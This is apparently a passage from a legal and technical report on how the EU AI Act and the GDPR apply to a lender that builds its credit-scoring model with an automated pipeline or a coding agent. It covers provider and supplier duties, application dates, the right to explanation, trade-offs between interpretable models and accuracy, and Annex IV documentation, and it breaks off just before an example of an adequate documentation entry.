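Automated model building can involve a company that sells the pipeline tool, a firm that runs it and a firm that uses the resulting model. The Act places most duties on the provider of the scoring system, who is responsible for its design, data, testing and technical documentation. The deployer has duties about how the system is used, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee it.

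The lender is the provider of the ensemble, even though software chose nearly all of its design. The lender decided what to predict, supplied the loan data and set the cut-off, while the tool's seller may not know that the data concerned loans. The Act covers firms that build systems for their own use as well as firms that sell them. Otherwise, nobody would have to answer for the design of a model built in-house, although it could refuse the same applicants as one that was sold. Because the lender is also the deployer, its modelling staff must write instructions that its lending staff must follow.

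The outcome changes with the way in which the lender obtains the model:

| How the lender gets its model | Provider of the scoring system | What the supplier owes the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a paid cloud pipeline on its own loans | Lender | A written agreement on information, access and help |
| Runs an open-source library | Lender | Nothing under Article 25(4) |
| Has a language-model agent write the pipeline | Lender | Unsettled |
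| Buys a finished scoring system under the seller's name | Seller | Everything a provider owes a deployer |
| Puts its own name on that finished system | Lender | Documentation, known limitations and technical access |

A seller of pipeline tools can still become a provider of a high-risk system through its own marketing. The European Commission looks at the instructions, contracts, sales materials and technical documentation together. If they present an AI system as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Forbidding credit scoring in the terms of service is not enough if the seller's website demonstrates the product on loan applications.

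It is less clear how this applies to a tool that cannot score anyone until a customer trains a model with it. One could argue that a cloud service that builds the model, hosts it and returns the predictions is itself an AI system, and that its seller promotes it for lending. The opposing argument is that no system for evaluating borrowers exists until the lender supplies its data, and that recital 88 of the Act describes tools for training models as something suppliers contribute to someone else's system. This second argument fits a tool sold without a trained model better than the first does, but it fits poorly if the seller supplies a ready-made credit model that the customer only adjusts.

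### When a deployer becomes the provider

Suppose the lender instead buys the finished scoring system, and the software company is the provider. Under Article 25(1), the lender still becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

A substantial modification is broadly one that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Rerunning the search on the lender's own 60,000 loans could replace the model family, the inputs and all the weights. If the software company had not planned for this, the lender would probably become the provider. A lender can also change a model's purpose without changing its code. If it started refusing loans based on a model that predicts which customers will respond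 to an advertisement, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists planned guidance on substantial modification.

After such a change, the original company is no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The AI Omnibus specifies that, where relevant, this help includes handing over technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, reporting known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing. The company owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A lender that wants to reuse a marketing model for credit should therefore read the seller's terms first, because it could have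 all of a provider's duties but no right to the documentation.

None of this applies to a lender that builds its ensemble with a pipeline tool. The lender is the provider from the start because it creates a new scoring system rather than taking over someone else's. A different paragraph governs what it can expect from the tool's seller.

### What the maker of the tool must supply

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art. The paragraph covers suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, and the AI Omnibus added suppliers of AI models.

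The duty concerns things "used or integrated" in a high-risk system. A cloud company could object that the lender used its tool to make the system, not in the system itself. Recital 88 weakens this objection because it mentions supplies for training, retraining, testing and evaluating models. It also says that suppliers need not compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets. The cloud company would have a case for withholding its optimiser's source code, but a much weaker one for withholding the record of the 200 candidates it trained on the lender's data.

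When the lender buys the pipeline as a cloud service, it should settle these points before the four-hour search, because some services may show only the winning model and a leaderboard and delete the rest after a time. The contract should give the lender access to the search log, the data preparation steps and the weights of the 12 models. It should also require the company to announce new versions of the tool, since a rerun on a different version may produce a different ensemble.

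The European Union also introduced fines for breaching this paragraph, of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The new penalty refers to "providers and operators", and the Act defines an operator as a provider, deployer, importer, distributor, product manufacturer or authorised representative. A company that sells only a model-building tool is none of these unless the tool is itself an AI system. An authority could therefore find it easier to fine the lender for having no agreement than the large cloud company that refused to sign one.

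If the lender takes the pipeline from an open-source library such as AutoGluon, the agreement is unnecessary. Article 25(4) exempts those who make tools, services, processes or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence. Without the exemption, volunteers who publish a free library could owe assistance to every bank that downloads it. The Act's recitals only encourage such developers to document their work. The recitals also exclude from the open-source exceptions any component that a supplier charges for or otherwise earns money from, for instance through paid support. A company that sells a hosted version of a free library would therefore need an agreement with the lender.

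The exemption covers the library's makers and does not reduce the lender's duties. The lender must document the ensemble as fully as if it had paid for the tool, but nobody is obliged to answer its questions. It can, however, read the code, stay on one version and keep every file the search produces. For an organisation with capable engineers, this may be more useful than a contractual promise of help. A small lender without them would probably do better with the cloud service and a good contract.

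### When a language model wrote the pipeline

If an agent wrote the pipeline, the lender may also want documentation from the maker of the agent's language model. Article 53 of the Act already requires makers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to give information about a model's capabilities and limitations to firms that intend to integrate it into their AI systems.

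Once the agent has written and tested the program, the lender can run it without the language model. On the ordinary meaning of "integrate", the lender is then not integrating the model into its scoring system, so the model's maker does not have to give it documentation under Article 53. The lender does integrate the model if the program calls it for each applicant, for example to turn a written job description into an estimate of job security, because the model then helps to produce the score.

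Article 25(4) gives the lender a better argument. The word "used" is broader than "integrated", the paragraph now mentions AI models, and recital 88 includes model development. The open-source exemption also excludes general-purpose models, so even the maker of a freely downloadable language model could not rely on it. The opposing argument is that if writing code for a high-risk system were enough, every coding assistant in a bank's software department would need its own agreement, however small its contribution. A court might distinguish between an assistant that completes a few lines and an agent that chooses the inputs, the model and the settings, but the text of the Act makes no such distinction.

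The legal uncertainty matters less in practice than it might seem, because documentation of a language model's general capabilities cannot explain why the agent created a particular column from the lender's loan records. The program, the agent's notes and the logs of its tests are much better evidence, and the lender can keep all of these itself. However, the lender needs the agent's supplier to let it export them and to tell it which version of the model did the work.

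### The dates after the AI Omnibus

The AI Act's high-risk rules for Annex III uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the European Parliament adopted a postponement on 16 June and the Council did so on 29 June. The amending regulation was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the original date. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

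| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's definitions and its first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything for which the Act sets no other date |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk classification, requirements and duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in regulated products |

For the lender's model, the postponed date is 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, including the classification rules in Article 6 and the supply-chain rules in Article 25, so the Act does not require the cloud company to sign an agreement with the lender before then. A lender that commits to a three-year cloud contract in early 2027 should still negotiate the terms of that agreement before signing the contract, because it will have less leverage afterwards. Special rules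 apply to systems already in use on 2 December 2027.

The GDPR already applies, so the lender must give its applicants the information and safeguards that data protection law requires, whatever the ensemble's status under the AI Act.

### Whether the right to an explanation already applies

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right could help an applicant whom a loan officer refused after seeing a predicted risk of 0.31. It is uncertain whether that applicant can use the right yet.

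The timetable suggests that she can. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, while the high-risk rules that the AI Omnibus postponed are all in Chapter III. Holistic AI's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* reproduces the amended provision on dates, under which everything without a date of its own applies from 2 August 2026. The lawmakers made dozens of changes to the Act but did not change Article 86. Their reasons for delay also apply poorly to it, since a lender does not need a technical standard or a national authority to explain why it refused a loan. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* shows that Article 86 refers to a high-risk system "listed in Annex III", and that list already includes credit scoring.

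The counterargument is that Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed in Annex III. Listed systems become high-risk through Article 6(2), which does not apply to them until 2 December 2027. On this view, Article 86 is in force but covers no systems until then. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* likewise ties the start of the high-risk requirements to the classification under Article 6, though its point is about those requirements, not Article 86. Applying the right to an explanation earlier would also have an odd result. The exemption in Article 6(3) starts on the later date too, so someone could demand an explanation now about a minor tool that the Act will exempt a year later.

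Other parts of the Act support the later date. Section 5 of Chapter III, which covers conformity assessment and registration, was also not postponed. Lawmakers almost certainly did not want providers to certify compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. They probably saw no need to postpone such provisions, which have no effect until the classification rules start.

The transitional rule in Article 111(2) also supports the December 2027 date. Apart from the bans, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that went into service before the new date only if the design changes significantly from that date on. The lender is an operator because it is a deployer, and any system that refuses an applicant in January 2027 must have gone into service before December 2027. So even if the lender's model were already high-risk, this rule would seem to release the lender from Article 86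 for the time being. The case for December 2027 is the stronger one, though the recitals could be read to support the earlier date. They describe the rule as relief for providers from design and certification duties, which have little to do with explaining a refusal, but the text of the rule is not limited in that way.

Official statements do not settle when the Article 86 right applies. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, gives the date as 2 August 2026, as does Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). Both were published before the AI Omnibus, when the classification rules were due to apply on the same day and the problem did not exist. The European Commission's *Article 86* page shows the article in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which confirms that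 it survived the amendment but not that anyone can yet rely on it.

Two national courts have asked the CJEU about Article 86. Case C-806/24 arose from a dispute between the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria and a consumer (Official Journal of the European Union, *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)*, 2025). According to EU Law Radar, the other case, C-245/25, includes a question on whether an expert's check of an AI-generated result satisfies the right in Article 86. Smith (2026) argued in May, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, that neither case could succeed on the basis of Article 86 yet. Both requests were made before August 2026, so the CJEU could answer or reject them without deciding how the AI Omnibus affected the application date.

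The dispute matters less for applicants whom the lender's system refuses without human review, because the GDPR already entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. It matters most for people whom an officer refuses after a real reassessment. If officers refuse about 3,200 people a month and one in a hundred asks why, the lender would receive about 512 requests in the 16 months between the two dates. It could decline them on the stronger reading of the Act. Answering them would take some staff time, but it would protect the lender if a court chose the earlier date and would show, well before December 2027, whether its staff can explain the ensemble's predictions.

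## Setting up the search so that the result can be explained

Before the four-hour search begins, the lender's staff make a choice that partly determines how well they can answer a refused applicant. They can let the pipeline use any kind of model and explain the selected model's predictions afterwards with separate software, or they can restrict the search to models that a person can read directly. Restricting the search often makes the selected model somewhat less accurate. Explanation software introduces errors because it usually only approximates what the model computes.

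### What a person can read off each kind of model

A scorecard is a table of points. It might give 40 points for a monthly income above €3,000 and 25 for one between €2,000 and €3,000, with similar bands for debts and employment. The lender refuses anyone whose total is too low. A refused applicant can check the total by hand and see which answer lost them the most points.

A short decision tree asks a few yes-or-no questions in turn, such as whether debts exceed 40% of income and, if so, whether the applicant is self-employed. The answers along the applicant's path are the complete reason for the prediction. Ordinary software picks each question without considering the ones that follow, which can make the tree larger than necessary. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) also tested a newer method that searches for a provably optimal small tree.

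An additive model has one curve per input. For the lender's data it could take this form:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{income}) + f_2(\text{debts}) + f_3(\text{employment})$$

Here $p$ is the predicted risk, $\beta_0$ is a fixed starting value, and each $f$ is a curve that someone can plot and inspect. The left side is the log-odds, a rescaling of the risk that lets the contributions add up. Suppose the starting value is −2.0 and an applicant's income adds 0.2, her debts 0.9 and her employment 0.1. The total is −0.8, which corresponds to a risk of 0.31. The cut-off risk of 0.25 corresponds to log-odds of about −1.1. The loan officer can therefore see that the applicant would have got the loan if her debts had added slightly less than 0.6, and can read the matching amount of debt from the debt curve.

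The best-known version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which builds its curves from many small decision trees. It can also include a surface for the combined effect of two inputs, such as income and debts.

All of these models show exactly how they reach a prediction, but not what causes borrowers to default. If people with high incomes also tend to have large debts, the debt curve depends partly on how much of the default risk the model has already attributed to income.

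### Ways to restrict the search

The simplest restriction is a short list of permitted model families. It should contain several readable ones, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which will suit the data. On 79 classification datasets, Billa and colleagues found a slight lead for EBMs and no stable ranking among most of the other readable methods. Measurable features of the datasets, such as their size, did not help predict which method would perform best. A poorly chosen family can perform much worse than the alternatives. On one of the seven datasets in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.358, a decision tree 0.932 and the opaque boosted-tree model XGBoost 0.974. F1 reaches 1 when a model finds every case and raises no false alarms.

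The lender can also cap the number of inputs. Twenty inputs allow more than a million combinations, so the software cannot train a model on each. It can instead rank the inputs with a quick statistical measure or search only promising combinations. A cap also fits the GDPR's rule that controllers should use only the data they need.

Another option is to let the predicted risk move in only one direction as an input increases. If the lender requires that risk never falls as debts rise, it can promise applicants that paying off debt will not count against them, as long as nothing else changes. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023) note in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* that lenders often need this property. But the rule can also remove a real pattern, because people with no debts may have no record of repaying any,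 and the model could not rate them as riskier than people with small loans.

Finally, the lender can limit interactions. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the other, for example when an extra €5,000 of debt matters more at a low income. In a boosted-tree model, the depth of the trees limits how many inputs can interact. With a depth of 1, each tree uses a single input, so the whole model is additive, while with a depth of 2, interactions can involve at most two inputs.

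### Searching for accuracy and simplicity together

Fixed limits force the lender to guess how much simplicity it can afford. A two-objective search avoids the guess by scoring every candidate on both accuracy and complexity, and returning a set of good compromises. Schneider and colleagues use the standard rule for comparing candidates. If $c_1, \dots, c_m$ are measures on which lower is better, candidate $\lambda$ dominates candidate $\lambda'$ when

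$$c_i(\lambda) \le c_i(\lambda') \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad c_j(\lambda) < c_j(\lambda') \text{ for at least one } j.$$

The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the trade-off curve, or Pareto front. Moving from one point on the curve to another improves one measure only by worsening another.

Suppose the lender measures complexity by the number of pairs of inputs that interact. Income, debts and employment form three possible pairs.

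| Candidate | AUC | Interacting pairs | On the curve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.772 | 0 | Yes |
| Additive model with an income–debts surface | 0.776 | 1 | Yes |
| Short decision tree | 0.748 | 2 | No |
| Best single boosted-tree model | 0.779 | 3 | No |
| Ensemble of 12 models | 0.781 | 3 | Yes |

The tree drops out because the additive model is simpler and more accurate. The search leaves the choice among the remaining three to a person's judgement.

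Schneider and colleagues measured a model's simplicity by counting its inputs, its interactions, and the inputs whose effect may change direction. They ran their search ten times on each of 20 classification tasks, for eight hours each time. In 40% of runs on average, the search found a model that dominated an XGBoost model tuned for accuracy alone. In 46%, it found one that dominated an EBM, but the scoring made this easier. Because the EBM method cannot drop inputs or guarantee the direction of their effects, the researchers counted an EBM as using every input, each with an effect that may change direction. This gave it the worst possible score on two of the three measures, however readable its curves were.

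A lender rarely needs the whole trade-off curve, because it would not use a model with an AUC of 0.60, however simple. *Constrained Multi-Objective Optimization for Automated Machine Learning* (2019) describes a method that lets users set limits, so that the software does not spend time refining trade-offs they would reject.

### What a readable model costs in accuracy

On loan data, limiting the search to interpretable models often lowers AUC only slightly. The table gives AUCs from *TabArena* for tuned linear models, tuned EBMs and four-hour runs of AutoGluon.

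| Prediction task | Linear model | EBM | AutoGluon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.798 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Credit-card default | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.787 |
| German credit | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.794 |
| Employees' job changes | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.805 |
| Use of coupons offered in cars | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.847 |

On the four credit tasks, the EBM's score ranged from 0.001 above AutoGluon's to 0.012 below. The largest gap was on German credit, where scores varied by about 0.02 between test rounds. The linear model fell much further behind on two of the four tasks. A good scorecard might do better than the linear model, because its bands can follow bends that a straight line misses. An EBM's surfaces for pairs of inputs can raise its score, so a model with only one curve per input might do slightly worse.

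The loss in performance is not always small. On the coupon task, the EBM trailed by 0.040, perhaps because a coupon's appeal depends on combinations of factors, such as the time of day and the type of shop.

Newer opaque models have widened the average gap. *TabAbax* (2026) published a TabArena ranking of 99 methods in November. In it, a tuned EBM has an Elo rating of 1220, compared with 1336 for tuned XGBoost and 1957 for the leader, a tabular foundation model. These ratings imply that the EBM would beat XGBoost on about 34% of datasets and the leader on fewer than 2%. But Elo ratings depend only on which method wins, so losing by 0.002, as on Give Me Some Credit, lowers a rating as much as losing by 0.040.

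Another measure, improvability, takes into account how far a method falls behind. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines it as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the given method's, averaged over datasets. It is 21% for the tuned EBM, 18% for XGBoost and 35% for the linear model. So XGBoost, whose models people can't read, trails the best method by almost as much as the EBM does. These averages cover all 51 datasets, many of them unrelated to credit.

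### Rudin's argument and the replies

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) cites her for the main concern that an explanation added after training may not match how the model actually works. An explanation that always matched would have to reproduce the whole model, and would be just as hard to read. If the lender's explanations were right for 95% of the 3,200 people it refuses in a month, 160 people would receive wrong reasons, and neither they nor the staff would know which explanations were wrong.

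Rudin also disputed that opaque models are generally more accurate on this kind of data. The credit results above mostly support her, though the results for the coupon task and the newest foundation models do not.

One reply to Rudin is that readability depends on the reader. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, observe that the weights of a linear model will probably mean nothing to a layperson. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy settings which found that models were not easier to explain just because they were readable. The lender would have to write a clear letter whether or not the model was readable. But with an additive model the letter can start from the exact contributions, so any errors would be in the wording, where staff can find and correct them.

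Defenders of opaque models can also answer that explanations are testable. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) rebuild a model's predictions from its explanation and measure how well they match the model's own predictions on new cases. But they found that some widely used quality measures gave a higher score to a deliberately damaged explanation than to the intact one, so a lender that relies on such a measure could approve bad explanations.

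*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and short trees, then moving on to additive models and measuring the improvement at each step. The measured improvement must then justify using a more complex model, and an automated pipeline can make this comparison with little extra effort.

### When a readable model is hard to understand

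A model can be readable in form but use inputs that nobody can interpret. Suppose a language-model agent creates a column that divides a loan applicant's debts by the median debts of everyone in the same batch. An additive model would show a clean curve for this column, but the applicant could not calculate her own value or know how to change it. Some conventional pipelines cause the same problem when they combine several columns into one. Restricting the model family does not prevent this, so the lender also needs a rule for inputs. The lender could allow only columns that a loan officer can describe in a sentence and calculate from one application form.

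Missing data cause a milder version of the problem. Most readable methods cannot handle gaps by themselves, so Billa and colleagues deleted incomplete rows and columns. The lender cannot delete an applicant, but if its pipeline fills a blank income with the median, the income curve will show a contribution for a figure she never gave. A separate "income not stated" input would make the effect of the missing income visible.

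Simplicity scores can also mislead. In the lender's trade-off table, the ensemble of 12 models counts as no more complex than a single boosted-tree model, because both let all three pairs interact. Counting parts would not solve this because, as *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) points out, a rule with two conditions, a leaf of a tree and a cell in an EBM's table do not express equal amounts.

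Even a single curve can be hard to justify. Schneider and colleagues note that EBM curves often bend sharply and change direction. If predicted risk rises between incomes of €2,100 and €2,200 and then falls again, an officer can read the curve but has no sensible reason to give. The researchers concede that a model that scores well on their measures can still be complex.

Billa and colleagues count coefficients and tree nodes because tests with people are hard to standardise across different kinds of model. A lender needs to know only whether its own staff understand its own model, which is easier to test. It could give ten officers the curves and 20 old files, and ask them to predict which applicants the model would refuse and name the main reason for each refusal.

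### Whether either law requires a readable model

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires lenders to use a particular type of model, but some general duties could favour a readable one.

Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design, requires controllers to take appropriate measures both when they decide how to process data and during the processing. The lender makes that decision, in part, when it sets up the search. Someone could argue for the additive model on the grounds that the lender must later explain its refusals however complex its model is, and that a model with exact explanations was available for a small loss of accuracy. Loredan, in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, quotes the commentator Rossetti, who asks whether processing that nobody can explain should be "simplified or even interrupted".

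The opposing argument is that Article 25 leaves controllers considerable freedom, because the choice of measures depends on the state of the art, cost, context and risks. Loredan herself treats explanation methods added to opaque models as an appropriate measure. She also cites an EU expert group that recommended traceability and auditing for systems whose individual outputs nobody can explain, which implies that such systems may be in use. Accuracy also protects people, because a less accurate model refuses more applicants who would have repaid.

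The opposing argument fits the text better, at least where explanations added afterwards work well. But a lender that never compared the two kinds of model would struggle to show that it had considered appropriate measures. The extra difficulty of explaining an opaque model also becomes harder to justify as the gain from using it shrinks.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. The duty covers how a provider designs the system, so one can argue that a good manual does not make up for a model that nobody can interpret. But the article requires sufficient transparency, not the greatest possible, and the Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Gyevnar and colleagues, writing about the draft Act, warned against reading its transparency rules as engineering instructions. They preferred to ask which design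 decisions help or hinder the purpose of those rules. Under that approach, an additive model helps, but it would still fall short if the loan officers could not understand its curves.

Gyevnar and colleagues also asked whether a provider is at fault if it picks an unsuitable explanation tool for a model that otherwise works properly. A lender with a readable model largely avoids that question because it doesn't need a separate explanation tool.

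### The lender's choice between 0.772 and 0.781

Part of the ensemble's lead of 0.009 may be luck, so the lender should compare both models on loans that the search never used.

It should also compare decisions, because AUC does not show how many people a change of model would affect. Suppose each model refuses the 1,200 riskiest of 12,000 fresh cases. The ensemble's group contains 384 people who defaulted, and the additive model's contains 372. With the additive model, the lender would make 12 more bad loans and refuse 12 more people who would have repaid. At €5,000 per default, the bad loans would cost €60,000, and the lender would also lose the interest from the 12 good borrowers it refused.

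The lender can weigh that against the cost of choosing, testing and maintaining explanation software for the ensemble, and the risk of giving people wrong reasons. With differences this small, the additive model is the better starting point. The version with one income–debts surface may be better still, since it recovers 0.004 of the 0.009 difference and adds only one chart for staff to learn. If the gap were as large as on the coupon task, the additive model would no longer be the better starting point, because it would wrongly refuse many more people.

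## Documenting a model whose design choices were made by search

The lender will need a file that shows how its model was developed, whichever model it keeps. Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes into service and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, and Article 18 requires the provider to keep the file for ten years. The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance, so no outside body has to approve the file. An authority may first read it years later, perhaps after a complaint, when the people who ran the search have left.

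The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. A lender that builds a model before then should still keep the evidence, because nobody can reconstruct a deleted search log.

### What the pipeline can fill in and what a person must write

Point 2 of the annex, reproduced on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, covers how the provider developed the system. An automated pipeline can supply much of this material, but hardly any of the reasons for the design choices.

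| Item in point 2 | What the pipeline can supply | What a person must write |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Methods and third-party tools | Steps, tool names and versions | Why the lender used them and what staff changed |
| (b) Logic, design choices, aim of the optimisation | Settings and weights of the 12 models, metric, scores | Reasons, assumptions about applicants, trade-offs |
| (c) Architecture and computing resources | Data-flow diagram, machine type, hours | How a score leads to a refusal |
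| (d) Data | Row counts, ranges, gaps, cleaning steps | Where the loans came from, who is missing, what counts as default |
| (e) Human oversight | Charts that help to interpret a score | Which of them loan officers need, and why |
| (f) Planned changes | Nothing before the next search | Which changes the lender foresees |
| (g) Validation and testing | Scores, logs, results by group if someone supplies the groups | Choice of tests and groups, signed reports |
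| (h) Cybersecurity | Access logs | The threats and the measures against them |

Item (a) includes "recourse to pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties". The lender therefore has to mention a language model that wrote the pipeline, even if the finished program never calls it and the model's maker owes the lender no information. A tabular foundation model needs more explanation, because it is a pre-trained system that remains part of the scoring system. In a non-binding guide that covers Annex IV, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), expects providers to say why they chose a pre-trained model, how they reduced its risks, and whether its maker developed it with high-risk uses in mind. If the search picked the model for its score, someone at the lender has to find those answers afterwards.

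Under item (b), AESIA asks for the importance of every parameter. The guide's example, an insulin pump, uses "parameters" to mean inputs such as pulse and blood sugar. Reporting the importance of every learned value would be impossible for the ensemble, which has 12 models. One boosted-tree model with 400 trees of depth 6 can hold 25,600 learned values at the ends of its branches. The provider in the guide's example also explains that it left out blood oxygen because it is difficult to measure and inaccurate. The lender can likewise explain the importance of income, debts and employment, and say which other data it decided not to use.

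The architecture in item (c) is easy to draw, but readers may not expect some of the connections in it. If the pipeline stacks models in layers, the diagram should show every path from an input, such as income, to the final prediction.

Item (d) can be longer than the lender expects, because each of the 12 models may prepare the data differently. One might replace a blank income with the median, while another treats the blank as a separate value. AESIA asks providers to describe how they handled missing values and how this affected the distribution of the data. It also asks them to justify every deletion of outliers and include a sample of the deleted records. That sample would put personal data into a file kept for ten years, which is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's rule against keeping such data longer than necessary. The lender could store the sample separately with an earlier deletion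 date and keep only a summary in the main file.

Item (g) of the annex requires test logs, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". AESIA lists the contents as the date, the data and system versions, the results and the signatures. Software can produce everything except the signatures. The pipeline's leaderboard contains validation scores, so the lender needs a separate report on loans that the search never used.

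The same item covers potentially discriminatory impacts. Narayanan found that very few of the eight tools in the thesis had dashboards with measures for particular groups. Users of the code libraries often had to write their own code or add other software. Even with a good dashboard, someone has to decide which groups to compare.

### Why "it scored best" is only part of the reason

Annex IV requires "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". A lender with a search log is likely to write that the ensemble scored best. This explains why the pipeline selected the ensemble over its other candidates, and a human modeller seldom has a better reason for choosing a tree depth of 6 over 5.

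Point 4 of the annex requires a description of why the metrics suit the system. Someone at the lender chose AUC or accepted it as the tool's default. AUC counts every wrongly ordered pair of borrowers as equally bad, whether the defaulter owed €500 or €50,000, so a search for the highest AUC cannot decide which errors matter more. AESIA's guide gives the example of an automatic system for granting aid, whose provider decides to accept slightly more wrongly approved claims so that fewer families lose aid by mistake, and documents the trade-off.

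A score also ranks a model only against the candidates the lender allowed. If the permitted list contained no additive models, the log cannot show whether one would have been nearly as accurate. Using the tool's default list does not justify the choice of candidates, because the tool's maker compiled that list without knowing that the data concerned loans.

The item mentions the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, but a single AUC covers all borrowers together. Suppose the ensemble orders pairs of employees correctly 79% of the time, but pairs of self-employed people only 70% of the time. If few borrowers are self-employed, the overall figure can still be 0.781. The ensemble may have scored higher than the other models by doing slightly better on employees and worse on everyone else, and the log would not show this.

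For the tree depth of 6, it seems enough for the lender to report the score, because the annex requires reasons only for "key" choices and nobody chose that depth. The handling of blank incomes needs a fuller explanation, even though the search decided that too, because replacing them with the median can move an applicant across the 0.25 cut-off.

A practical way to decide which design choices need a reason is to check whether a different choice would change who gets a loan. If it would, the lender can still find a reason for keeping the design after the search, even though nobody had one when the search produced it. For example, the lender can run a second version of the model with a separate "income not stated" input, count how many decisions change, and have someone decide which version to keep.

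### What a sufficient record contains

The Act does not define how much of a search the provider must record. AESIA's guide comes closest, since it asks for a list of the experiments, the criteria for validating them and their effect on the choice of model. A search log is almost exactly such a list. To let an outsider check the lender's reasons as well, the record should contain:

- the search space, meaning the permitted model families, the range of each setting and the data preparation steps, with reasons for anything that staff excluded;
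- the metric, why it suits the decision and what it ignores;
- the full search log, including candidates that crashed and runs that staff abandoned;
- random seeds, software versions and the type of machine;
- the runners-up, including the simplest model that came close;
- every human intervention, with the person, the date and the results that person had already seen.

Abandoned runs matter because the more candidates a lender tries, the more chance inflates the best score. If an analyst runs a 200-candidate search three times and files only the best run, the log lists 200 candidates when the lender tried 600. A reader of the file would then underestimate how much the winning score is due to chance.

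Seeds make the software's random choices repeatable, but with a four-hour limit, a faster machine tries more candidates and may end with a different ensemble. The lender could make a rerun much closer to the original by stopping after 200 candidates instead of after four hours.

The file needs the runners-up's predictions as well as their scores, so that the lender could later compare how any two candidates treated self-employed borrowers without training either of them again. In cross-validation, each candidate predicts the risk of every past loan once, so 200 candidates produce 12 million predictions. At eight bytes each, these take up only about 96 megabytes. They are also personal data about the 60,000 borrowers, so they need a deletion date. Totals for whole groups can stay in the file after that.

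A log that software writes during the search is better evidence than an employee's memory, but anyone with access can edit an ordinary log file. The lender should store a read-only copy as soon as the search ends, along with a checksum, a short code that no longer matches if someone alters the log.

### Whether an agent's notes count as a rationale

A language-model agent often writes down reasons for its design choices. When it adds a column that marks blank incomes, for example, it might write that they are common among the self-employed and that marking them could help.

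There is a fair case for accepting an agent's notes as the rationale for design choices. Annex IV does not specify who must write the rationale. It requires responsible persons to sign test reports, but has no similar requirement for design choices. The agent also writes its notes during the work, while human modellers often fill in the documentation weeks later.

The note is itself an output of the language model, so it can sound sensible without describing what led the agent to write the code. It is also not evidence about borrowers.

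The best solution is to file the notes under item (a), as part of the history of development, and to treat a note as a rationale only after a named employee has checked and adopted it. To check the note about blank incomes, the employee could count the records. If the self-employed make up 15% of borrowers but 60% of those with blank incomes, the agent was right about the data. The employee must then decide whether the lender wants to raise someone's predicted risk for leaving the income field blank, which is a matter of lending policy rather than data.

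An agent may write hundreds of notes in one run, so staff can limit this check to notes on steps that remain in the final program. They should not delete the other notes. If the agent noted that a column works as a stand-in for nationality, the lender has written evidence of a problem and needs to show how it responded.

### A bad entry and an adequate one

A poor entry for the lender's ensemble could read:

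> We used AutoML. The software tested 200 models in four hours and chose the most accurate one (AUC 0.781). It handles missing data automatically. The model uses no sensitive data, so it treats everyone equally.

The last sentence is wrong as well as vague. A model with no input for age can still refuse young people more often, because income and employment vary with age. An adequate entry would be longer:

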